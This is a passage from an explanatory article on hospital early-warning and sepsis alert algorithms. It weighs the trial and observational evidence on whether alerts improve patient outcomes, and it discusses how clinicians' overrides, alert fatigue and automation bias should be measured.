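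These results come from a simulation, and the researchers estimated the 10% and 60% with a clinician at the hospital. They applied the same two figures to every patient, although staff are presumably more likely to ask for a check on someone who looks ill. If so, an alert adds less for the sickest patients than in the simulation, and more for those who are deteriorating without looking ill. A hospital can estimate its own figures by running the algorithm silently and recording which flagged patients staff check anyway.

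## Whether better prediction leads to better outcomes

A system with lower error rates than the one it replaces helps patients only if someone responds to its alerts and treatment works better when started earlier. The benefit also has to outweigh the harm to people treated because of false alerts.

In the earlier example, a new system caught 20 more of the 400 deteriorating patients than the old score and raised 580 more false alerts. Suppose staff already know about 10 of the 20, respond to the alerts for 8 of the others, and save one in ten of the patients they reach early. The system then prevents 0.8 deaths per 10,000 patients. If one in ten of the extra false alerts leads to antibiotics or fluids, 58 patients get treatment they don't need, and one death from complications would cancel the gain.

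Researchers seldom check what happens after an alert. Of the 46 publications that Mann and colleagues reviewed, only a few reported results from hospitals that had put a tool into use. The most reliable results come from trials that randomly assign which patients or wards get alerts, because the groups with and without alerts are then likely to be otherwise similar.

### A kidney alert that was right by definition

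Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, which doctors diagnose from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. A computer can check for that rise exactly. Records mention the condition in fewer than half of the patients who have it, so an alert can often give clinicians new information. If accurate detection were enough to help patients, a kidney alert should be one of the easiest to make effective.

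Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested these alerts on 6,030 patients at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. When a clinician opened the chart of a patient who met the criteria, the record software enrolled the patient and randomly assigned them to a pop-up alert or to usual care. For usual-care patients, the software logged the alert without showing it to anyone. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the usual-care group had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury, so the alert made no detectable difference overall.

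At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 59 patients in the alert group died (15.6%), compared with 33 in the usual-care group (8.6%). At the four teaching hospitals, deaths were slightly less common with alerts, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Wilson and colleagues had planned to analyse each hospital separately, but grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results. The non-teaching finding is also based on just 92 deaths. It could also be due to chance, but a hospital without junior doctors in training would be unwise to assume so.

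Nobody has explained the extra deaths. Clinicians ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients when they saw the alert, compared with 34.8% when they didn't, even though the alert's order form offered only low-risk tests. Fluids can harm some patients, but the measured changes in care didn't seem to account for the deaths. In Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021), Wilson suggested that clinicians might be giving too much fluid or getting distracted, and said, "We don't have one clear culprit". Distraction is plausible because the system generated 226,316 alerts, or about 38 per patient, including silent ones.

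Acute kidney injury has no definitive treatment, so a doctor who learns of it sooner may not be able to treat it any better. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. It found that alerts led to more referrals to kidney specialists and more dialysis, and that kidney injury progressed less often, but patients were no less likely to die. Sepsis alerts have a better chance of helping because antibiotics can treat sepsis. The algorithm's sensitivity and PPV don't measure this advantage, because it comes from the treatment.

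### The CONCERN trial

The best randomised result in favour of an early-warning system comes from CONCERN, which predicts deterioration from how nurses keep records. A nurse who is worried about a patient tends to take more observations than the rules require and write more notes. The algorithm detects these patterns and shows a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name, which every nurse and doctor on the team can see. The icon doesn't interrupt anyone, and the hospitals kept their existing rules about when to call for help.

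*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) randomised 74 wards and intensive care units at four hospitals in the north-eastern United States, half to show the CONCERN icon and half not to. The analysis covers 60,893 hospital stays. According to NEJM Clinician, 0.55% of patients died in the icon group and 0.95% in the usual-care group, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. After adjustment for age, illness and other differences, the risk of death at any given time was 35.6% lower with the icon. Unexpected transfers to intensive care were about 25% more likely, as one would expect if staff recognised trouble earlier.

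That is a very large effect for a coloured icon, and the way the researchers counted deaths may have inflated it. They followed each patient only until the first bad event, so they didn't count deaths that came after sepsis or an unexpected transfer to intensive care. The icon group had more of these transfers, so more of its deaths could have gone uncounted. At the usual-care rates, it would have had about 314 counted deaths and 447 transfers, but it had 181 deaths and 505 transfers. Even if all 58 extra transferred patients had died in intensive care, the icon group would still have had about 75 fewer deaths than expected. The extra transfers therefore can't explain the whole result, but the 35.6% figure doesn't show what happened to deaths overall.

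The researchers also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order before any bad event. A red icon might prompt a doctor to discuss such an order with a dying patient, who would then be excluded from the icon group's results. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, found that these orders rose from 99 to 135 after two wards in a British hospital began sending automatic alerts.

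Patients also moved between units that had the icon and units that didn't, so the researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. Such movement can undo randomisation. In a trial of CoMET, a predictive display, clinicians tended to move patients who seemed sicker into beds where the display was on. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, therefore judged that trial at high risk of bias. They also cite a correction that cut CONCERN's adjusted reduction in length of stay from about 9% in the preprint to 4%.

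CONCERN probably helps patients, but by less than the headline figure. It also complicates the rule that researchers should stop counting an algorithm's predictions once clinicians suspect a problem. CONCERN would score badly under a strict version of that rule, because it works only when a nurse is already concerned. An alert can still save lives in that situation, because the nurse's worry may not reach the doctor who can act on it, and the icon shows it to the whole team.

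### The SCREEN trial

SCREEN, a trial by Arabi and colleagues at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia, tested a much simpler alert. It fired when a patient met two of the three qSOFA criteria (fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered mental state) within 12 hours. The alert prompted nurses and doctors to assess the patient and gave them a list of recommended tests and treatments.

The trial used a stepped-wedge design in which all wards started with the alert running but hidden from staff (*Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*). About every two months, another group of wards switched to visible alerts, in random order. The design is popular with hospitals because every ward eventually gets the alert. Its drawback is that patients treated without the alert mostly come from earlier in the trial than those treated with it.

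SCREEN ran from October 2019 to July 2021. According to Critical Care Reviews, 5.2% of patients in the hidden-alert group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 11.8% in the visible-alert group. In-hospital deaths by day 90 were almost identical, at 3.1% and 3.2%. After adjusting for the period and other differences, the researchers estimated that visible alerts had cut the risk of death by 15%, with a confidence interval from 7% to 23%. They reason that the later patients were sicker, so an unchanged death rate means that care had improved. They may be right, but the estimated benefit depends entirely on whether the statistical model adjusted accurately for the pandemic.

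The estimated number of lives saved also seems too high for the amount of extra treatment patients received. The researchers' estimate of one death prevented for every 206 patients screened implies about 143 deaths prevented among the 29,442 patients in the visible-alert group. The alert fired for 4,299 of them. About 330 more of these patients received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, and about 370 more started new antibiotics during their ward stay, than expected from the rates among patients with hidden alerts. That extra treatment would have had to work far better than fluids or antibiotics usually do to save 143 lives. Some patients may have received the same drugs sooner or had closer attention, which these counts miss, but a smaller effect is more believable.

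The adjusted results for other outcomes were mixed. Fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure, and fewer acquired drug-resistant bacteria. But emergency calls for cardiac or respiratory arrest, new dialysis and *C. difficile* (a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics) were all more common with visible alerts. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* attributes these increases to overtreatment. It also objects that the trial counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died counts as a survivor. The overtreatment criticism relies on the same adjustments that the article distrusts for deaths, so it doesn't prove harm, but it is a good reason to measure the side effects of treatment whenever a hospital introduces a sepsis alert.

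### Other randomised trials

In an early trial of ward alerts, Bailey and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned some general medical wards at an American teaching hospital to have an algorithm page the nurse in charge when a patient seemed likely to deteriorate. Patients who triggered alerts were far more likely to die or go to intensive care than those who didn't, so the prediction worked, but sending the alerts didn't reduce either outcome.

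Yin and colleagues searched for all randomised trials of such systems outside intensive care and found 28. Only six small trials, with 13,716 observations in total, were similar enough to include in the main analysis of deaths. An odds ratio below 1 means fewer deaths than with standard care.

| Type of system | Odds ratio for death | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scores with fixed rules | 0.91 | 0.35 to 2.30 |
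| Predictive models | 1.22 | 0.61 to 2.31 |
| Continuous monitoring with sensors | 0.70 | 0.36 to 1.29 |

All three intervals are wide enough to include both a major benefit and serious harm. The main analysis left out CONCERN, which mixed ordinary wards with intensive care, and SCREEN was included only in a secondary analysis because of its 90-day follow-up. Adding SCREEN moved the estimate for rule-based scores to 0.86, still with no clear benefit. These results don't support a supplier's claim that a more sophisticated algorithm will save more lives, though they don't show that predictive models are useless either. The review found no trial that compared the three types directly.

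### Why weaker studies look better

Non-randomised studies tend to report larger benefits than randomised trials. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a kidney-alert trial, lists ten earlier non-randomised studies, seven of which found that patients did better. The three randomised trials before it found less benefit and, in some groups, possible harm. Studies of sepsis alerts show a similar contrast. The meta-analysis *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* concluded that alerts reduce deaths and that machine learning adds to the benefit, but the randomised trials that Yin's group combined show neither effect.

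Comparisons of patient outcomes can be confounded by which alerts clinicians respond to. A 2022 evaluation of TREWS, a machine-learning sepsis system used at five US hospitals, compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert was confirmed later or not at all. Patients with a prompt confirmation were less likely to die. But clinicians decide which alerts to confirm promptly, and those patients may differ from the rest in ways that affect survival.

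Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis trigger alerts, and responding quickly has no effect. Half have typical sepsis, of whom 10% die, and half have a confusing mixture of illnesses, of whom 30% die. Doctors recognise typical cases more easily, so they confirm more of those alerts promptly.

| | Typical cases | Confusing cases | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed promptly | 400 | 200 | 40 + 60 = 100 | 16.7% |
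| Confirmed late or never | 100 | 300 | 10 + 90 = 100 | 25.0% |

A researcher who compared the two rows would conclude that prompt responses cut deaths by a third. The bias can also make prompt responses look less effective than they are, if doctors rush to the patients who look closest to death. The TREWS researchers adjusted for recorded differences in how ill patients were, but couldn't adjust for unrecorded factors, such as how obvious the case looked or how short-staffed the ward was. A ward that is too busy to answer an alert is probably also late with antibiotics and observations.

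A before-and-after study avoids this problem by comparing all patients after the system starts with all patients before it. Researchers using this design reported fewer sepsis deaths after COMPOSER, a deep-learning sepsis model, went live at two emergency departments in San Diego. However, Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) warn in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* that other events occurring at the same time can strongly confound such studies, so they planned a stepped-wedge study. In Subbe's study, deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263, but a new consultant, a mild winter or a different mix of patients might also explain the drop.

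Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor has better evidence than most because the health system introduced it in stages. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals using the system with patients who reached it at hospitals where the system wasn't yet live. Mortality within 30 days of the alert was 16% lower in the first group, with a confidence interval from 10% to 22%. The comparison included everyone who reached the threshold, whether or not staff responded, so it avoids the problem with TREWS. However, the hospitals didn't adopt the system in random order, so differences between hospitals and periods could still explain part of the gap.

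### Calling the rapid response team in New Jersey

The 2026 study by Nahass and colleagues at RWJBarnabas Health, which found the fall in deaths among high-risk patients mentioned earlier, is also a before-and-after comparison. That design can't prove that early bedside visits can reverse deterioration, although Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, writes that the study "proved" it.

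The raw death rates imply a 24% drop in the odds of death, but the drop was only 18% after the researchers adjusted for how ill patients were. So patients in the later period were less ill by the recorded measures, and they may also have been less ill in unrecorded ways. The comparison may also be distorted because the study includes only patients whose score went above 60. If training led nurses to record more observations, more patients with a brief or mild abnormality might have crossed 60, which would lower the group's death rate without preventing any deaths.

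Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the rapid response team visited 37.5% of high-risk patients after the change, up from 25.3%. For every 100 such patients, the team visited about 12 more, and there were, after adjustment, roughly 3 fewer deaths. If the extra visits were the only cause, about one in four of them would have had to prevent a death. Earlier visits to patients the team would have seen anyway could account for some of the benefit. The researchers credit a combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic messages to the team. That explanation is sensible, but it means another hospital can't expect the same result from installing the score alone.

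### Better comparisons without a trial

Some studies come closer to a randomised trial. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) uses a regression discontinuity design to study 9,938 patients at one academic hospital that used the Epic Deterioration Index. The design compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, who should be almost equally ill but do not set off an alert. The researchers found that the alert lowered the combined rate of rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests by 10.4 percentage points.

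This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, although it applies only to patients near the threshold. The choice of outcome is more of a problem. This hospital counted fewer rapid response calls as a success, while the alerts in New Jersey were supposed to produce more of them. In CONCERN, transfers to intensive care rose while deaths fell. Calls and transfers are easier to misread than deaths because staff who have seen the alert decide whether to call or transfer, so a change in either may reflect better care, worse care or just a different routine.

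Another approach is to also follow wards that never get the alert. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a scoping review, describes a Canadian study that did this for a system called CHARTwatch. The study compared 13,649 admissions to general medicine with 8,470 to specialist units that had no alerts. With this method, called difference-in-differences, if deaths fell from 5% to 4% in wards with alerts and from 5% to 4.5% in wards without them, researchers would attribute only half a percentage point of the drop to the system. This removes the effect of hospital-wide trends, provided that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the alerts.

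### What staff did after the alert

The systems differ as much in what follows an alert as in how they make predictions.

| System | Who gets the alert | Response | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney alert at Yale | everyone who can write orders, whenever they open the chart | optional tests, no recommended treatment | no change overall, higher at two hospitals |
| Bailey trial | the nurse in charge of the ward | left to the nurse | no change |
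| SCREEN | the patient's nurses and doctors | assessment, with recommended tests and treatment | lower only after adjustment |
| CONCERN | the whole team, as an icon | existing hospital rules | lower |
| Advance Alert Monitor | nurses at a remote centre, who contact the hospital | rapid response nurse assesses the patient | lower, not randomised |
| RWJBarnabas | the rapid response team's phones | team assesses the patient | lower, not randomised |

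A common reading of this evidence is that the response to an alert matters more than the algorithm. The two systems with no clear plan for treatment had no measurable effect, and two of those with good results send alerts to people whose job is to go and see the patient. The Epic Deterioration Index also supports this reading, because it predicted deterioration less well than NEWS at Yale but seems to have helped patients somewhat in New Jersey. RWJBarnabas also limited the number of messages by suppressing alerts for patients who are already in intensive care or receiving comfort care, or who have had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

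CONCERN doesn't fit this pattern, because it has the best randomised result but the least prescribed response, since it only displays an icon. Perhaps nurses and doctors discuss a patient sooner when they both see the signal. But the systems in the table also differ in their patients, their algorithms and the quality of their studies, so we can't tell from it how much of the benefit comes from the response. Yin and colleagues make the same point about the randomised trials. To find out, researchers would have to give the same alerts to two groups of wards and vary only who responds.

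A hospital needs more evidence before launch when it is making a bigger change. If it replaces NEWS with a more accurate score, and an alert still brings the same visit from the same team, lower error rates are a fairly good guide to whether patients will benefit. Error rates are a much weaker guide if the hospital adds alerts for a new condition or lets an alert start treatment. In those cases it should look for a trial of a similar alert with a similar response, and if there isn't one, it should study its own launch as an experiment.

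### A staged launch

A hospital can introduce a system in four stages and stop at any of them.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Test on past patients | whether error rates match the comparator's | whether the system works on live data |
| Silent run | live error rates, alert burden, how many flagged patients staff are already treating | what staff will do with alerts |
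| Limited rollout with a comparison group | how staff respond, whether treatment changes, very large effects on outcomes | small changes in deaths, rare harms |
| Monitoring after full launch | worsening performance, falling response rates, problems on particular wards | what would have happened without the system, unless some alerts stay silent |

The first stage, a test on past patients, costs little because the hospital already has the records, and a system that performs clearly worse than NEWS at this stage doesn't need further testing. But old records can be misleading about timing. A blood result may carry the time when a nurse drew the sample, even though the laboratory didn't post it until an hour later, so the test can give the algorithm information that it wouldn't have had at that point in real use.

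A silent run exposes this kind of error because the system has to make its predictions from the data that has arrived so far. If someone also checks a sample of flagged patients and finds that staff had already noticed the problem in nine cases out of ten, the hospital can predict that the alerts will help few people. The run should be short, since the system will sometimes flag a patient whom nobody is treating. The hospital should decide beforehand whether the person checking the sample will step in when that happens and, if so, count those cases separately.

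Trials with a hidden-alert group also have to keep staff from seeing that group's alerts. In SCREEN, nurses acknowledged alerts for 12% of the flagged patients in the hidden-alert group, probably because some of these patients had moved to wards where the alert was visible. When staff see these alerts, the two groups become more alike, which can mask a real effect.

### Rolling out to some wards first

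*RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that RWJBarnabas piloted the tool at one hospital in May 2023, tried it later that year at three others whose response teams were organised differently, and adjusted it in response to clinicians' comments before extending it to the rest. This gradual rollout is a good way to find practical problems. If the health system had also randomised the order in which the remaining hospitals adopted the tool, and logged silent alerts at those still waiting, it could have run a stepped-wedge trial with little extra work.

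*AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients on four units at a single hospital, Mount Sinai. Some units received alerts, while on others the system generated alerts without sending them. The unsent alerts identify patients who would have triggered an alert, so researchers can compare them with similar patients whose alerts were sent. Mount Sinai didn't assign the units at random, and with only four of them, one very good or very bad team could have determined the result.

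Assigning individual patients at random avoids that difficulty, and the kidney trial showed that ordinary record software can handle the assignment. But the same doctors treat both groups, so they may learn from the alerts and apply what they learn to patients in both groups, which makes the alert look less useful than it is. Wilson and colleagues enlarged their trial by 20% to allow for this, but acknowledged that a larger sample wouldn't remove the bias.

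Few hospitals can detect an effect on deaths among all their patients. The SCREEN trial needed an estimated 65,250 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 3.13% to 2.46%. A comparison restricted to flagged patients needs far fewer, because a larger share of them die. To have the same chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 15%, a hospital would need about 900 flagged patients in each group, and more if it randomises whole wards. In a smaller rollout, a hospital can still measure how soon staff reach the bedside, how many patients get antibiotics or fluids, and how many of those patients did not need them. If none of these measures changes, the alert is very unlikely to be saving lives.

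### Deciding in advance when to switch off

Once a system is in use throughout the hospital, people get used to it, and its supporters can explain away almost any month of bad results. The hospital should therefore write down before launch which results would make it pause the alerts and who will check for them.

The kidney trial had such a rule. An outside board reviewed the data during the trial, under guidelines that called for stopping if the halfway analysis showed harm with a P value of 0.005 or less. But the board looked at all six hospitals together, and the overall result was neutral throughout. By the end, the difference in deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals had a P value of 0.003. A rule that covers only the average can miss serious harm at one site, so the hospital also has to look at wards or sites separately and accept that this will produce some false alarms.

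Suppose a hospital flags 300 patients every quarter, and 20% of such patients died during its silent run, so it expects 60 deaths per quarter. If it agrees to pause the system after any quarter with 74 or more deaths, chance alone will trigger a pause about once every ten years. If the system raised the death rate to 25%, the rule would catch the increase in any one quarter a little more than half the time. The rule is a useful safeguard against a disaster, but a rise from 20% to 21% would probably go unnoticed for years.

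Monitoring deaths is therefore not enough. A hospital can also set limits for measures that change sooner, such as the number of alerts per day, the share of flagged patients whom staff see within the agreed time, and the PPV. Given the SCREEN results, a hospital with a sepsis alert should also set limits for *C. difficile* infections and new dialysis. A falling PPV can mean either that the algorithm has got worse or that staff are preventing the events it predicts. A hospital can tell these apart with confidence only by keeping a small, random share of alerts silent, which is easier to justify before a good trial has shown that the alerts benefit patients.

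The hospital also needs a score to fall back on. If it has withdrawn NEWS2, switching off the algorithm leaves the wards with no score, and managers will hesitate to switch it off even when the figures justify it.

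## What it means to challenge an alert

Clinicians are required to challenge alerts on the assumption that they can catch an algorithm's mistakes. Hospitals often try to check this by counting overrides. But a nurse who examines the patient and finds nothing wrong can leave the same entry in the record as one who closes the alert without reading it. A hospital therefore has to decide which responses it wants from clinicians before it can count them.

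### Five responses

Suppose the nurse caring for the woman who had bowel surgery gets an alert for possible sepsis, and the hospital's protocol calls for blood cultures.

| Response | What the nurse does |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge | confirms that she has seen the alert, without deciding anything yet |
| Dismiss | closes the alert without checking the patient |
| Challenge | checks the alert against the patient and tells a colleague, or writes in the record, what doesn't fit |
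| Override | declines to draw the cultures |
| Escalate | asks a doctor or the rapid response team to decide |

These responses can overlap. The nurse might challenge the alert but draw the cultures anyway, because they do little harm and she could be wrong. She might override it without challenging it, by skipping the cultures on a busy night. Or she might doubt the alert at first, find that the woman's belly is hard, and then agree with it. That still counts as a challenge, because she questioned the alert, looked for evidence and reported what she found.

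General distrust of the algorithm is not a challenge in this sense. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of clinicians using a system that recommends sepsis treatment, some participants dismissed its advice because they thought it had learned from clinicians less skilled than themselves. They may have been right, but the same reason would justify rejecting the advice for every patient.

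Record software rarely captures these differences. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) describes an alert at a Pennsylvania teaching hospital that appeared whenever a doctor opened the chart of a patient who met the criteria. The doctor could open the chart without doing anything else, open a treatment advisor, or pick a reason why the patient didn't need sepsis treatment. A doctor who chose the first option might have ignored the alert or gone straight to the bedside. Doctors couldn't pick "already being treated" as a reason, though about a third of the trainees who disliked the tools asked for that option.

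Acknowledgement rates have the same weakness. Staff at Yale acknowledged only 13% of the more than 140,000 alerts that the Epic Sepsis Model sent in the first ten months of 2023, according to the *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* from AgileMD, which sells the rival eCART score. The figure doesn't show how often staff were already treating the patient when they left an alert unacknowledged. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, blames alert fatigue and workload as much as the model. For the TREWS sepsis system, *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. That response rate is much higher, but it doesn't show whether clinicians were right about the 62% they didn't confirm.

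### Right and wrong alerts

Whether a response to an alert turns out well depends on the patient's condition. In the table below, "acting" means doing more than a bedside check, such as starting treatment or calling the response team.

| | Patient is deteriorating | Patient is not deteriorating |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, staff act | good: early treatment | error: unnecessary treatment |
| Alert, staff reject it | error: a correct warning goes unused | good: no unnecessary treatment |
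| No alert, staff act | good: staff catch what the system missed | unnecessary call or treatment |
| No alert, staff don't act | error: both miss the patient | good: routine care continues |

Checking a patient at the bedside doesn't count as acting on an alert, because most alerts are meant to prompt that check. A nurse who responds to a false alert and finds nothing wrong has made no mistake, but giving two litres of fluid to a patient who turned out to be fine would be one.

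The table sorts responses by what later happened to the patient, which staff can't know when they respond. A nurse can examine a patient carefully and reject an alert for good reasons, and the patient can still deteriorate four hours later. A hospital should count that case as an error when it measures how well staff and the algorithm work together, but it shouldn't treat the nurse as careless.

Discussions of challenging alerts usually cover only the top half of the table, where the algorithm raised an alert. In the earlier group of 10,000 patients, the existing score flagged 200 of the 400 who deteriorated, so the other 200 had no alert to challenge. Staff have to notice these patients themselves, and a low score may discourage them from looking. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on nursing, describes a novice who delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because "the system did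 not flag anything". In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), a hypothetical nurse moves on from a patient tagged "low risk", but the algorithm has missed hours of rising heart rate.

A low score is only weak evidence that a patient won't deteriorate. Of the 8,000 patients whom the existing score didn't flag, 200 (2.5%) deteriorated, which is only 1.5 percentage points below the 4% risk for all 10,000 patients. If a nurse thinks an unflagged patient looks grey, her observation is much better evidence than the low score. But no message prompts her to challenge the score, so she has to raise the concern herself.

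### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into two types. An error of commission is following incorrect advice, such as treating a patient because of a false alert despite a normal examination. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, as with the novice nurse's delay.

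Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to alerts after many false or unhelpful ones, and it leads staff to reject correct warnings. A nurse can have alert fatigue and still rely too much on the system, closing alerts by reflex while assuming that patients without alerts are safe. A general instruction to be more sceptical of the system might make her less likely to act on incorrect alerts, but it could also make her ignore more correct ones.

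Complaints of alert fatigue are very common. In Hijjawi and Ssentongo's survey, 50 of the 80 trainees who knew about the sepsis alert said it fired so often that it caused fatigue. Only 13.7% of the hospital's trainees responded, and those annoyed by the alert may have been more likely to respond. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found that alerts had mainly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined those effects. Some staff ignored alarms that could have signalled deterioration, and others switched alarms off.

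A whole hospital can also stop using an alert. The University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported too many alerts. EHRIntelligence reports that across 24 hospitals, the share of patients who set off a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% around that time. COVID-19 causes fever and fast breathing, so more patients met the criteria, and the algorithm's threshold did not change.

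Fatigue may also reflect a nurse's wider working conditions. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* surveyed 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital and classed 27% as over-trusting AI, 41% as balanced and 32% as resistant. Of the factors measured, alert fatigue was most strongly associated with an intention to override. The resistant nurses also felt least safe speaking up in their teams. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the nurses who most distrust alerts may be the least likely to say why, and so may dismiss alerts more often than they challenge them. However, the survey asked about intentions at a single time and didn't observe what nurses did.

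### Why an override rate measures nothing by itself

Suppose three wards each receive 100 alerts, of which 10 are true, and each ward overrides 90.

| | True alerts acted on | False alerts acted on | Overrides | Share of overrides that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90 | 100% |
| Ward B | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 90 | 90% |
| Ward C | 0 of 10 | 10 of 90 | 90 | 89% |

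All three wards have an override rate of 90%, even though ward A judged every alert correctly, ward B did no better than picking ten alerts at random, and ward C missed every deteriorating patient. The last column is nearly as misleading. Most of the alerts are false, so most overrides will be correct whatever the staff do, and ward C could report that 89% of its overrides were appropriate.

Published override rates come mostly from medication alerts, which warn about problems such as allergies and drug interactions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of those overrides appropriate. That range is so wide that a hospital can't infer from a high override rate that its clinicians are careless or that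 its alerts are bad.

A hospital needs two rates, the share of true alerts that staff act on and the share of false alerts that they act on. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends analysing such decisions with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell right from wrong from how much evidence they want before they act. The usual measure of the first is

d′ = z(share of true alerts acted on) − z(share of false alerts acted on)

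where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means that staff can't tell true alerts from false ones, as on ward B.

Suppose ward D acts on 8 of the 10 true alerts and 18 of the 90 false ones, while ward E acts on 5 of the true ones and 4 of the false ones. Ward D overrides 74 alerts and ward E overrides 91. Both have a d′ of about 1.7, so their staff are equally good at telling true alerts from false ones, but ward E's staff require stronger evidence before they act. If managers told them to override less, they would catch more deteriorations and treat more patients unnecessarily, but they wouldn't get better at telling the alerts apart. For that, they would need better information about the patient or more skill in using it.

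### The Ohio State experiment

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, tested how nurses respond to good and bad predictions. Their participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. As the researchers describe it in AI Frontiers, each participant reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient, on a scale up to 10. Every case came with a display of the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other data. The researchers varied what the algorithm added to it:

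- nothing
- a percentage showing how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- annotations that highlighted the data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the percentage and the annotations

Participants did well if they were more concerned about the patients who had emergencies than about those who didn't. Compared with working without the algorithm, they performed 53% to 67% better with its most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with its most misleading ones.

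These percentages measure how much the algorithm changed the gap between participants' concern for emergencies and their concern for other cases. They don't count missed patients or wrong treatments. Suppose that, without the algorithm, participants' concern averaged 7 for emergencies and 4 for other cases, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% decline would reduce it to zero, meaning participants were equally concerned about both groups. A 120% decline would make it −0.6, meaning they were slightly more concerned about the other cases than about the emergencies.

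The algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses handled easily by themselves. When those cases came with misleading predictions, participants got them wrong too, so they didn't make up for the algorithm's weaknesses. Further analysis suggests that participants couldn't reliably tell when a prediction was right, and that they hadn't simply stopped trying or handed the decision to the algorithm.

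Adding the annotations to the percentage made no significant difference, even though they pointed to the evidence a nurse would need to challenge the prediction. Shown alone, the annotations had an effect similar to that of the percentage, but weaker. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo said that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". A nurse can use a single number much more quickly than a set of highlighted readings that still need interpreting. The annotations also marked which data mattered but included no warning that the prediction might be wrong.

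Most participants in the experiment were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show how experienced staff would respond. Participants read cases on a screen, so they couldn't look at the patient, ask how she felt or check on her again ten minutes later. They also reported only how concerned they were, and a nurse who is a little less worried may still call the doctor.

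The results also do not show whether the algorithm would help or harm patients on balance, because that depends on how often its predictions are badly wrong. If nine predictions in ten improved performance by 60% and the tenth worsened it by 108%, the average would still be a gain of about 43%. The researchers object to relying on such an average because it can hide a rare but catastrophic failure.

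Experience seems to protect clinicians only partly from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers. The researchers planted the wrong suggestions, and a bedside nurse has more information than a single image provides, but the result makes it hard to assume that senior clinicians will catch errors that students miss.

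### Explanations as a safeguard

Developers often respond to this problem by showing clinicians why an algorithm reached its conclusion. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this in a randomised trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw some predictions from a reasonable model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

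| | Change in diagnostic accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
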